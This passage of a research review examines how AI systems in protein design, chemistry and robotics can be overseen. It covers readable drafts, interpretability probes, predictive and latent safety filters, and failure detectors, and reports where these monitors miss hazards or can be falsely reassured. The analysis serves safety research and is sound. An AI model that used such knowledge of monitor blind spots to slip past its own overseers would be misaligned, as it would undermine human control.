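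The filters gave the drafts an influence that didn't depend on how ESM3 used them, since a bad backbone never reached the next stage. But information could also reach the sequence without passing through the backbone, because ESM3 still had the original prompt, with its amino acids and exact coordinates, when it wrote the sequence. In the later rounds, the sequence and structure could each change the other, so the final structure may partly result from the sequence instead of having produced it.

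Models of this type make it difficult to say which part came first. *Unlocking Multimodal Protein Language Models at Inference Time* (2026) explains that one of them, DPLM-2, learns the joint distribution of sequence and structure together with the distributions of each part alone and of each given the other. Write s for the sequence and z for the structure tokens. The rules of probability allow two routes to the same pair:

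p(s, z) = p(z) · p(s | z) = p(s) · p(z | s).

The first route drafts a structure and then writes a sequence for it, while the second writes the sequence first and then adds a matching structure. If the model has learned these distributions perfectly, the finished pairs look the same either way, so an overseer needs a record of the order in which the model generated the tokens. Even when the structure comes first, measuring how much the sequence depends on it would require a swap test, like the edits to driving models' text.

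In other joint models, some information bypasses the readable draft in a form that no one can read directly. Wanasekara and colleagues describe La-Proteina, which generates a position for each amino acid along with a vector of hidden values. A decoder uses both to produce the sequence and the remaining atoms. Someone who inspects the positions can see the path of the chain, but the hidden values can determine which amino acids it contains.

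For these models, the usual refolding test can also measure the wrong thing. If ProteinMPNN writes eight new sequences for a generated backbone, the result shows whether the backbone is usable, but not whether the model's own sequence would fold into it. Wanasekara and colleagues recommend evaluating the model's original sequence and backbone as a pair in a separate test.

### Synthesis routes as drafts

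Small molecules, such as most drugs in tablet form, allow more informative drafts. A model that generates molecules directly may propose one that no chemist can make. SynFormer, the system in *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Navigating Synthesizable Chemical Space* (2024), instead generates a recipe for making the molecule. Apart from start and end markers, the recipe contains only two kinds of token, one for purchasable ingredients and one for reactions.

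The tokens are in postfix order, with the ingredients before the reaction that combines them. A recipe for aspirin could read "salicylic acid, acetic anhydride, acetylation". A longer recipe could read "A, B, reaction 1, C, reaction 2", which means combining A with B by reaction 1 and then combining the product with C by reaction 2.

ReaSyn, from *Rethinking Molecule Synthesizability with Chain-of-Reaction* (2025), outputs more of this information, including the reactants, reaction type and intermediate product at each step. The format imitates the reasoning traces of language models and provides a training target at every step. Software can also check each step by applying the given reaction to the given reactants and comparing the result with the model's product. A chemist can then look for steps that follow the reaction rules but would be unlikely to work in the lab.

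A recipe for a molecule determines the output more closely than any written plan determines what a car or robot does. A driving system can output "stop" while the car keeps going, but the recipe defines the molecule, so a chemist can work out how changing an ingredient changes the product without running the model again.

However, an overseer can't tell from the recipe why anyone should want the molecule. Both systems can start from a molecule that a person or another model has proposed, for reasons the recipe doesn't include, and then look for a recipe that leads to it or to something similar. The overseer also needs to compare the product with the proposed molecule, since a small change that makes a molecule easier to produce might also change what it does in the body.

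A list of reactions also does not show how well they will work. A reaction may attack the wrong part of a molecule, produce an impurity that is hard to remove, or convert only some of the material. If each of five successive steps converts 80%, only about 33% is left at the end. Even if the reactions work well, an overseer needs other models and eventually experiments to find out whether the product is effective or poisonous.

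### Looking inside protein models

Protein language models learn from amino-acid sequences much as ordinary language models learn from text, and researchers have applied the same interpretability tools to both. *InterPLM* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small protein model, ESM-2-8M. The autoencoders expanded the 320 neurons in each of the model's six layers into more than 10,000 features, and far more of these features matched known biological concepts than the original neurons did.

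*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extended the method to a version of ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters. It tested the features on about 31 million amino acids against 476 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which biologists label parts of proteins. A feature matched a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5. Recall was calculated over labelled regions rather than individual amino acids.

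| Model | Type of autoencoder | Concepts matched, of 476 |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters | Matryoshka | 72 (15.1%) |
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters | TopK | 95 (20.0%) |
| ESM-2, 3 billion parameters | Matryoshka | 233 (48.9%) |
| ESM-2, 3 billion parameters | TopK | 233 (48.9%) |

The larger model's features cover about half the concepts, which is a good result for a method that starts without labels. But a match can be loose, since a feature that finds every labelled region passes the threshold even if it is right only slightly more than a third of the time. Each autoencoder had 20,480 features, and the best one produced 2,677 pairs of a feature and a concept, so at most about 13% of its features matched a concept. The rest may represent biology that Swiss-Prot doesn't label, or nothing useful.

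Steering gives some evidence that the model uses the features. When *InterPLM* changed a feature's value, the model's predictions changed in interpretable ways, even at positions in the protein where nobody had intervened. This shows control over the model's predictions, but Wanasekara and colleagues note that researchers still need to connect such interventions to real mutations and laboratory measurements before they can say whether a feature controls a property of the protein itself.

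Another approach builds the named concepts into the model from the start. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) inserts a layer of human-named concepts into a protein language model. People can read the layer to see which concepts the model is using, or set a concept's value to change the whole protein it generates. The model still has to place individual amino acids, so it presumably uses other information alongside the named concepts. The concept values themselves can also leak extra information, as they did in the models that classified handwritten digits. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that models of this type have so far been small and have had few concepts compared with its own language model, which has over a hundred thousand concepts.

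Unlike a protein's backbone, a model's internal features could in principle reveal which biological patterns the model relied on. But neither replaces measuring what the protein does.

### Who can judge a draft?

A structural biologist can see whether a backbone blocks its own active site, and a chemist can spot an implausible reaction. But there are usually too many drafts for people to read all of them. Hayes and colleagues had tens of thousands of candidates for the 88 places in their first experiment, so they used software for most of the selection.

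A large competition tested how well designers could predict success from everything they could read. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* (Kosonocky, Abel and colleagues, 2026) reports on 28 teams that designed small proteins to recognise CD20, a molecule on the surface of lymphoma cells. The organisers built each protein into a receptor on human T cells, a type of immune cell, and tested whether it made the cells multiply when exposed to CD20. Of the 12,000 designs, 707 (5.9%) did so. The teams' success rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%.

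Each team had ranked its submitted designs by how likely it thought they were to succeed, based on folding scores and other measures. No team's ranking had a significant positive correlation with success in the T cells, and two had a significant negative one. The scores could still be useful, because the teams had already used them to discard weaker candidates, and the remaining designs are harder to rank. T cells can also work better with moderate binding than with very strong binding, so a ranking that favoured the tightest binding could place the more successful designs lower.

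Some of the warning signs were in the sequences, where few people had looked. The table compares designs whose teams used ProteinMPNN or a close variant against the rest.

| Result | With ProteinMPNN or variant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Too scarce to measure after the growth test | 53.9% | 2.0% |
| At least doubled growth in response to CD20 | 6.6% | 3.4% |

Many of the missing designs had helices made mostly of two amino acids, lysine and glutamate. Kosonocky and colleagues suspect that long repeats of these made the cells' protein-building machinery stop early. A program could find such repeats by counting letters in the sequence, while a refolding check only tests the shape. Filtering on this and other features would have nearly doubled the success rate, but the researchers chose the filters after seeing the results, so the filters need to be tested on new designs.

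*Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors* reports a similar pattern with a different amino acid. RFdiffusion's binders contained more alanine than those from a competing method. This probably makes their surfaces pack poorly and bind weakly, even though the designs passed the recommended computer checks.

A protein can also work for a reason that its draft doesn't show. Seven of the competition's ten leading designs activated T cells in individual tests, but four of those seven showed no measurable binding to CD20, their intended target. Kosonocky and colleagues suggest that many weak contacts acting together, or some other mechanism, may explain this. The binding test used the small proteins outside the receptor, so it may also have missed contacts that occur on a living cell.

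Laboratories can test a draft's explanation by changing the part supposedly responsible for the protein's function. Watson and colleagues designed proteins to hold a nickel ion with a particular histidine, an amino acid. When they replaced that histidine in 17 designs, binding weakened markedly or disappeared in all of them. Hayes and colleagues replaced two amino acids that should have formed the light-emitting part of their fluorescent protein, and the glow vanished. These experiments resemble erasing the truck that a driving model cites, except that they test the physical protein and not just the model that designed it.

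None of these studies gave reviewers only the drafts and measured how many bad designs they caught. The competition's rankings come closest, but the teams were judging their own work and had sequences and scores as well as backbones.

Deliberate misuse calls for other safeguards, such as DNA manufacturers screening the orders they receive. Screening examines the sequence a customer wants made, so it doesn't require a readable draft from the model that designed it. Wanasekara and colleagues argue that wider access to design models should come with safeguards tested against what those models can do.

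## Which controllers have a plan that can be inspected?

A controller repeatedly reads its sensors and sends the next command to a machine, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. Some controllers calculate a full plan before every command. Others produce only a forecast or a subgoal with each command, and some output nothing but the command. Controllers that calculate a full plan give an overseer the most to check, and they are the only kind whose plan is certain to determine what the machine does next.

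### Controllers that calculate a plan

Engineers have long used model predictive control, which chooses a whole series of commands at once. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, write the problem for the next N steps as

minimise J(u₀, …, u_N₋₁, s₀, …, s_N), subject to sₙ ∈ S, uₙ ∈ A and s_N ∈ T.

Each u is a command, and each s is a state that a model of the machine predicts. J is the quantity the controller minimizes, such as distance from a target. S and A are the sets of permitted states and commands. T is a set of states in which the machine can safely remain for as long as necessary, such as standing still.

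The machine carries out only u₀, the first entry in the plan. The controller then measures the new state and solves the whole problem again. Because u₀ is the next command, an overseer doesn't have to edit the plan to find out whether it affects what the machine does. The overseer can also read the cost function and the limits, because engineers wrote them down. The plan's later entries are less certain, since they depend on the model's predictions and the controller will replace them.

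Most learned policies don't work this way, but the same calculation can check their commands. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, call this a predictive safety filter. A policy proposes a command a, and the filter solves the problem above with the cost

J = ‖a − u₀‖².

The filter searches for a plan that stays within the limits, ends in the safe set and starts with a command as close as possible to the proposed one. If the proposed command can begin such a plan, the machine carries it out unchanged. Otherwise, it carries out the closest command that can. If the filter finds no new plan, it continues with the last one it found, which already leads to the safe set. Because the filter uses only the proposed command and the current state, it could equally supervise a student driver, as Wabersich and Zeilinger note.

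### A braking example

Suppose a car approaches a wall at speed v and can brake at a rate b. It needs a distance of

d = v² / (2b)

to stop. At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, this is 10 metres.

Now suppose the wall is 12 metres away and the policy proposes to keep going at the same speed. A simple filter checks the proposal ten times a second and brakes fully if following it would leave the car too little room to stop. The first proposal leaves 11 metres and the second leaves 10, so the filter accepts both. The third would leave 9, so the filter brakes and the car stops just as it reaches the wall, though a real filter would add a margin.

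A plan that has the car still at full speed 8 metres from the wall fails the same check, because even with full braking the car would hit the wall at about 4.5 metres per second. The plan fails whether the cause is a wrong distance estimate, an intention to brake a moment later or a goal of hitting the wall.

The check depends on the braking figure. On a wet road the car might manage only 4 metres per second squared and need 12.5 metres to stop. A filter still set to 5 would accept a plan that left 10 metres for braking, and the car would again hit the wall at about 4.5 metres per second. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), Wabersich and Zeilinger acknowledge that minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make a filter fail. They add a second calculation that always has a solution and steers the machine back towards states where the filter works, though this can't help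 a car that is already too close to the wall to stop.

### Filters for learned robot policies

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for VLAs and for diffusion policies, which generate motions by removing noise. The filter turns each action chunk into a trajectory. Before every short stretch, it checks that the robot could complete the stretch and then brake to a stop along the same path without harmful contact. The check covers everywhere a nearby person could reach in that time. If the check fails, the robot carries out the most recent stopping motion that passed.

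The researchers tested this on a real arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a person's hand and put a fork in a mouth. The measured trials of the fork task used a printed face. Without the filter, the robot broke the safety limits in 56% of time steps on average. With it, there were no violations, and average task success was about the same (80% with the filter, 79% without). The limits concern contact that could happen, so a violation doesn't necessarily mean the arm hit anyone. Each check took 0.2 milliseconds.

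On the sorting task, a filter that stopped the arm on its planned path succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 43% for one that pushed the arm away from the person. Römer and colleagues found that the pushes often left the arm in positions unlike any in the policy's training data, from which it struggled to recover. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) describes a compromise that adjusts the whole chunk of actions together instead of one action at a time. This reduced jerky corrections, and in a real-world test the arm went around a fragile bottle and finished its task.

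Whether a braking arm will knock over a cup is much harder to predict than where the arm will stop. Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore let the filter learn its model from data, using several neural networks. The filter accepts only plans that stay where the networks' predictions largely agree, since an error in the model could otherwise let an unsafe plan pass. In simulations of a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a drone, this filter led to fewer violations than an earlier one based on neural networks. However, the tested version used simplifications that removed the method's formal guarantees.

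*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) measured how accurate such a model has to be. A VLA proposed an action chunk, and a filter used an exact copy of the simulator to predict whether the chunk would break a safety rule, such as by pushing the wrong object. If so, the filter tried 15 other chunks. If those were all unsafe too, it tried two simple movements that lift the gripper. On the LIBERO benchmark and a harder variant, the filter raised the share of episodes without violations by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points.

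Small errors in the copy removed much of this gain. When the median error in the positions of untouched objects was 3.18 millimetres, the filter lost 70% of its benefit on one set of tasks and 34% on another.

Learned models also had trouble telling the proposals apart. Bolla measured this with AUROC, the probability that an unsafe case gets a higher danger score than a safe one, where 0.5 is chance. Across different situations, a model that saw only the scene and not the proposed action scored 0.864, and models that saw the action did no better. When comparing actions within one situation, the models that saw the action scored only 0.551 to 0.560. A monitor can therefore recognise dangerous situations well and still be almost useless for choosing a safe plan.

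The fallback movements mattered more than the choice between proposals. In over 40% of the decisions where the first proposal was unsafe, none of 64 alternatives was safe. Bolla tested the parts separately on only one policy, and there trying only the fallbacks recovered most of the gain. This supports always keeping a safe fallback available. However, the exact simulation was too slow for a moving robot, which needs a new decision every quarter of a second. A decision took 5 to 8 seconds when the first proposal was unsafe.

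### Policies trained on predicted futures

A world model can also be a place to train a policy. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes DreamerV3, a well-known example, as learning "in imagination", which means that the policy practises on futures that the world model predicts. The main parts of such an agent are

z = E(o), z′ = f(z, a), picture = D(z), a = π(z).

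The encoder E compresses the observation o into a latent state z. The dynamics model f predicts the next latent state after an action a. The decoder D turns any latent state into an image, so an overseer can watch the world model's predictions as a short video.

A Dreamer policy π chooses each action directly from the current latent state z, and no later stage uses the picture. The film is a forecast made by running the policy and the world model forward, not a plan that the policy follows. Other agents, such as TD-MPC2, have no decoder and so provide no film.

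A decoded picture can omit a small object that z contains and the policy uses, because a few wrong pixels hardly affect the decoder's training score. Conversely, z may omit something that was plainly visible to the camera. Researchers have studied this second problem in latent safety filters, which use z to detect danger. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) presents such a filter for hazards that are hard to describe with equations, such as those involving liquids. The filter relies on z retaining whatever matters for safety, and *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows that policies can be unsafe when z doesn't.

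*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested this with a ball that a planner pushes through a simulated maze. The maze contained a block, and only the camera images showed where it was. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. They compared filters that read different latent states, with each filter's threshold set to let through about 2% of all dangerous pushes.

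| What the filter reads | Scene pairs it told apart | Dangers from the block it let through | Safe pushes it refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's latent state | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| A latent state also trained on safety labels | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| A separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The planner's encoder received images of the block but discarded that information. Its latent states for the two scenes in a pair were almost identical, so a film decoded from them couldn't have reliably shown where the block was. The overall miss rate was 2%, but it was 15% for the one hazard the filter couldn't detect.

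With the filter that used a separate encoder, the ball reached 72% of the reachable goals, the same share as with no filter, while collisions with walls fell from 37% to 6% of episodes and collisions with the block from 11% to 1%. The filter on the planner's own latent state blocked so many pushes that the ball reached only 39% of the goals. These results come from one maze and one world model, but they suggest that a monitor should process the raw sensor data itself.

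A world model can also predict the wrong future. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that world models can hallucinate in unfamiliar situations, which makes dangerous actions look safe. A film of such a prediction would falsely reassure an overseer. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation, and adjusts its caution to the size of the error. An overseer could likewise compare the film with the camera images that follow, but this reveals an error only after the machine has acted.

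### Safe subgoals, unsafe routes

Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides control between two policies. A high-level policy regularly issues a subgoal, and a low-level policy chooses actions to reach it. If the subgoal is a position, an overseer can plot it on a map. However, as with the image subgoals used for robot arms, the low-level policy also receives the current state, and the subgoal does not specify the route.

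Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot can break a safety limit on its way to a safe subgoal, for example by accelerating too hard. In the braking example, a subgoal 6 metres before the wall is a safe position, but it doesn't specify a speed, and a car that passes it faster than about 7.7 metres per second can't stop in time. The robot might also cut through a dangerous area between two safe points.

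Their method, ITES, trains both levels to be safe. A cost model estimates whether each subgoal lies in a safe area. For the low level, a world model predicts where the policy's next few actions would lead, and the cost model scores a randomly chosen step of that prediction. The researchers found that checking the subgoal's position wasn't enough even for the high level, because it could choose a safe spot that the low-level policy couldn't easily reach because an obstacle was in the way. They therefore also penalised subgoals likely to lead to violations later in the episode.

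They tested the two levels separately with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, counting the steps it spent too close to a wall, with a limit of 25 per episode. Making only the subgoals safe reduced the count substantially, but it still varied because the robot could exceed the limit on its way to a subgoal. Adding low-level safety reduced both the count and its variation.

The full method reached the goal in 88% of episodes at an average cost of 15.2, so even a successful robot spent some time too close to the walls. Gorbov and colleagues report that ITES consistently met the limit, but they give a spread of ±17.3 around the average cost. If this is the standard deviation across their five training runs, at least one run must have exceeded 25.

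ITES also offers less protection than a safety filter. It uses the safety scores only as penalties during training, so nothing blocks a dangerous action once the robot is running. To block such actions, an overseer would have to check the low-level policy's commands as well as the subgoals.

### Plans inside agents that output none

Some agents plan without producing anything that an overseer can read. The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have studied a type of network called DRC, which learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, meaning it wasn't given a world model to plan with. It receives the board and outputs one move at a time.

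In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

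To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the activations so that the probes read the long route. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they changed. When the routes were for pushing a box, it did so in 56% to 81% of levels. Changes based on untrained probes worked much less often, in 28% to 34% of levels for the agent's own routes and 4% to 32% for box routes.

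*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar changes in difficult standard levels. Its probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The table compares how well several probes predicted the future with how often changing the activations altered the agent's behaviour as intended. The last column counts a success if any of the alternatives worked, because changes that would have left a box stuck tended to fail.

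| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Intended effect, average | Intended effect, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 0.86 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 0.72 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 0.74 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 0.54 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Three of these probes could predict the agent's behaviour to some extent but offered little control over it.

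The two studies seem to disagree about the agent's own direction, but they changed different things. Bush and colleagues blocked a whole short route in purpose-built levels and repeated the change at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the current square in ordinary hard levels, and they note that the activations for other squares still contained the old plan.

A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains more of the difference. The researchers could read the plan without probes. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each of which holds one value per square. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. The channels for the agent's own movement affect its moves only when it isn't pushing a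 box, so changing them while it is pushing one has no effect.

Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. When the researchers edited the channels for box and agent movement to make the agent take a different move, it took the move they chose 88.1% of the time. But they couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they describe the network as only partially reverse-engineered.

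Sokoban was an unusually favourable case. The network has only about 1.3 million parameters, and its memory has the same layout as the board, so researchers knew where to look for information about each square. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. It would also be much harder to guess which quantities make up the plan of a robot with cameras.

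An overseer with a copy of the game could instead run the agent ahead and watch what it does. This would reveal the agent's future moves without access to its activations, but it wouldn't show what the agent was planning at the time. Outside a game, this approach would also require a very accurate simulator, as in Bolla's experiments.

### When faithfulness stops mattering

Faithfulness matters when an overseer judges one thing by another, such as a path by the written reason for it. With a predictive safety filter, the machine carries out either a command that has passed the check or a fallback that passed earlier. The check doesn't depend on the policy's reasons, which can be false, hidden or missing. The overseer still needs to know whether the model predicts the machine and its surroundings accurately enough, and whether the limits cover the harm in question.

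The second question limits the approach to harms that someone can specify in advance. A filter can stop a robot arm from striking a patient, but it won't stop the arm from handing over the wrong medicine unless someone has specified which medicine is right. A plan can also pass every check on the next few seconds and still be part of a longer course of action that an overseer would have stopped.

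Even the Sokoban agent could have a filter of this kind. Before each push, a separate program could search for a solution from the resulting position and block the push if there was none. The program wouldn't need access to the agent's plan. It would prevent dead ends, but an overseer who wanted to know which box the agent planned to move 30 steps later would still have to read the activations.

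## Does reading activations detect failures better than reading outputs?

The most direct comparison between reading activations and reading outputs comes from robot arms, where researchers have tested both kinds of failure detector on the same runs. A failure detector scores an attempt while the robot is still working and raises an alarm if the attempt seems likely to fail, so that the robot can stop or ask for help. Some detectors read the policy's activations, and others read only its action chunks, which are outputs the robot has not yet carried out. Neither kind consistently performs better, and the result depends partly on how early the detector has to make its prediction.

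### A probe on the last layer

*SAFE* (2025) introduced a probe of the same name that reads a VLA's last layer, just before the model turns the activations into an action. Researchers had already trained similar classifiers to detect made-up answers from language models. In the simpler version, SAFE-MLP, a small network g turns the activations e at each step into a number, a function σ squeezes that number between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total:

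s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(e_t)).

Training raises the score in failed runs and lowers it in successful ones. Training needs only the final result of each run, so nobody has to mark when a failure began. A second version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

A lower alarm threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more successful runs. ROC-AUC, the measure Bolla used for safety filters, measures performance across all thresholds. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of failures caught against the share of successful runs flagged. Random guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

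The table gives SAFE-MLP's ROC-AUC, in percent, on tasks not in its training data. STAC-Single measures how much each action chunk disagrees with the previous one. The last column gives the best score among several methods that sample ten actions at every step and compare them.

| Policy and benchmark | SAFE-MLP | STAC-Single | Best method with ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 73.5 | – | 65.4 |
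| π₀-FAST, LIBERO | 80.4 | 81.2 | 85.3 |
| π₀, LIBERO | 73.3 | 69.4 | 75.2 |
| π₀, SimplerEnv | 84.8 | 70.4 | 73.7 |

SAFE-MLP averages 78.0 and STAC-Single 73.7, but STAC-Single's average excludes OpenVLA, which outputs one action at a time and so has no overlapping chunks. In the three settings where both methods were tested, SAFE-MLP averages 79.5. Most of its lead comes from SimplerEnv, where each of two simulated robots had only one unseen task. In two of the four settings, a method that used only actions did best, although sampling ten actions made those policies 1.5 to 2.2 times slower.

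### Setting the alarm

These detectors choose the threshold by conformal prediction, which starts from runs known to have succeeded. Suppose an engineer has 99 of them and will accept false alarms in 15% of successful runs. The engineer records the highest score in each run, sorts the 99 values from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the 85th. If a new successful run resembles the old ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at most a 15% chance of exceeding the threshold.

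SAFE uses a version whose threshold changes during the run. In both versions, the guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. It also requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true for an unfamiliar task.

### Two numbers from the robot's commands

In SAFE's examples from a real robot arm, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for earlier warnings in the action chunks alone.

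Suppose a policy plans H steps at a time, carries out the first s and then replans. Two consecutive chunks then both contain commands for the same H − s steps. Write a(k | t) for the command that the policy plans at time t for time k, and D for the number of values in each command. The first signal, temporal consistency error, is the average squared disagreement over the shared steps:

TCE_t = (1 / ((H − s)D)) · Σ ‖a(t+i | t−s) − a(t+i | t)‖², for i = 0 to H − s − 1.

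It is large when the policy keeps changing its mind, for example by planning to move left and then, at the next replan, moving right. For OpenVLA, it becomes the squared difference between consecutive actions, divided by D. The second signal, action chunk magnitude, is the overall size of the commands:

ACM_t = √( Σ ‖a(t+i | t)‖² ), for i = 0 to H − 1.

Large values often reflect the oversized corrections that come before a failure. A small recurrent network estimates the probability of failure from the two signals, the time elapsed and an encoding of the task instruction. It receives no images or activations.

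Huang and colleagues computed ROC-AUC from the first quarter of each run.

| Policy and benchmark | ActProbe, seen tasks | SAFE-MLP, seen tasks | ActProbe, unseen tasks | SAFE-MLP, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, LIBERO | 80.1 | 77.3 | 71.4 | 58.9 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 76.3 | 80.9 | 73.8 | 67.9 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 77.4 | 74.2 | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| π₀.₅, RoboCasa (single-stage) | 70.0 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 71.0 |

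ActProbe led by 9.0 points on average on unseen tasks, but SAFE-MLP led on seen tasks in two of the four settings. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because *SAFE* used the highest score from the entire run. A full run may include the robot dropping the pot and carrying on without it, while in the first quarter often nothing has visibly gone wrong.

Huang and colleagues think activation probes overfit because a policy's activations mix what the robot is doing with what the scene looks like. Suppose the policy often failed on the training tasks with a red stove. A probe with thousands of inputs, trained on only 50 runs per task, can learn to predict failure from the red stove, and that prediction stops working when the kitchen changes. ActProbe can't learn this association because it doesn't receive the image.

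ActProbe can also use the task instruction to detect failures. On coffee-making tasks, its ROC-AUC was 82.3 with the correct instruction, 62.8 with none and 40.0 with one from an unrelated category. SAFE-MLP scored 77.4. Without the instruction, ActProbe fell behind SAFE-MLP in two of five task categories, so its other two signals are not always enough on their own.

None of the detectors did well when Huang and colleagues moved them from simulation to a real humanoid robot without further training. ActProbe was correct on 11 of 24 runs, SAFE-MLP on 5 and STAC-Single on 1, while random guessing would be correct on about 12.

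### Later comparisons disagree

Two other groups have since compared their own detectors with both SAFE and ActProbe. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) ran OpenVLA 1,400 times under disturbances such as a moved camera, dimmer light or a reworded instruction. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to mark when each failed run went wrong, and gave credit only for alarms raised at or before that moment. It also ignored thresholds that would flag more than 40% of successful runs. On its scale, a detector that gave each run a random score at the start would get about 20.

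| Comparison on unseen tasks | SAFE-MLP | ActProbe | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, first quarter of the run | 64.8 | 73.8 | 50 |
| Zhu and colleagues, after 30 actions | 72.9 | 76.0 | 50 |
| Zhu and colleagues, after 60 actions | 80.6 | 81.3 | 50 |
| Podolinsky and colleagues, by the marked failure, average of five simulated settings | 38.2 | 21.4 | 20 |

ActProbe's lead nearly disappears between 30 and 60 actions, which fits the idea that activation probes catch up as a run goes on. In the last row, both SAFE versions beat ActProbe in all five settings, and ActProbe averaged little better than guessing. This result is harder to explain because the test was supposed to measure early warning.

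The policies may be part of the reason. *FailureSpot* (2026) reports that different VLAs tend to fail in different ways. In one common pattern, consecutive action chunks stay very similar while the task keeps failing, so a check for disagreement misses the failure. Podolinsky and colleagues also read activations from the middle of the model instead of the last layer. Three of their five settings had well over a hundred training tasks, which makes it harder for a probe to rely on a few familiar scenes. Each group also had to retrain its rivals' detectors, possibly less carefully than its own, and in all four papers the new detector performed best overall.

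A high score early in a run can also reflect a hard situation rather than anything wrong in the robot's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues found that the type of disturbance, estimated from the first image and instruction, gave a ROC-AUC of 67.4 on its own. Bolla's safety filters also identified dangerous situations much better than dangerous actions. An overseer who wants to know whether a particular attempt is failing should therefore compare runs of the same task under the same conditions.

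### Combining the two

Zhu and colleagues' own detector gives the cleanest comparison because it uses the same simple model, logistic regression, for every set of inputs. The action inputs are 14 statistics, such as the average size of the commands in each direction. The activation inputs are a compressed average of the last-layer activations since the tenth action.

| Inputs | ROC-AUC after 60 actions |
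|---|---|
| Type of disturbance | 67.4 |
| Type and actions | 79.1 |
| Type and activations | 83.4 |
| All three | 85.0 |

In this study, activations were more useful than actions for detecting failures, and adding actions to activations gained only another 1.5 points. But ActProbe, which reads actions, slightly beat SAFE-MLP, which reads activations, so how a detector summarises its inputs can apparently matter as much as which inputs it gets. These results all come from one policy on ten tasks.

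Even the combined detector would raise many false alarms if it flagged a run whenever its score passed 0.5. By the 60th action, it would have flagged 84% of the runs that later failed and 51% of those that later succeeded. When only the score at the 60th action counted, it flagged 71% of the failed runs and 13% of the successful ones.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combined the signals without using any failed runs for training, which is useful because collecting failures can be expensive or dangerous. Their activation check measures how far the current last-layer activations f lie from those in the policy's training data:

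(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

where μ is the average and Σ describes how the activations normally vary together. A deviation counts for more in a direction where the training data hardly varied. Their action check resembles ActProbe's first signal but divides the disagreement by the arm's speed, since a centimetre matters more when the arm is moving slowly and precisely. The system raises an alarm if either check passes its threshold.

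The action check worked well when a failing robot made fast, jerky movements. The activation check was better at catching robots that repeated the same failed grasp or fell back on a habitual movement that didn't suit the scene. The robot's commands can be smooth during these failures.

Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination of the action and activation checks is reliable across tasks. But the action check alone scored higher on average in their results for six real-world tasks and two policies. I averaged the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher for detectors that catch many failures with few false alarms. The action check scored 0.89, the combination 0.86 and the activation check 0.82. For one policy on a kitchen task, adding the activation check lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.74. The combination has a clearer advantage in simulation with the other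 policy, where it raised alarms earlier than the action check at comparable accuracy.

### Bounds on missed failures

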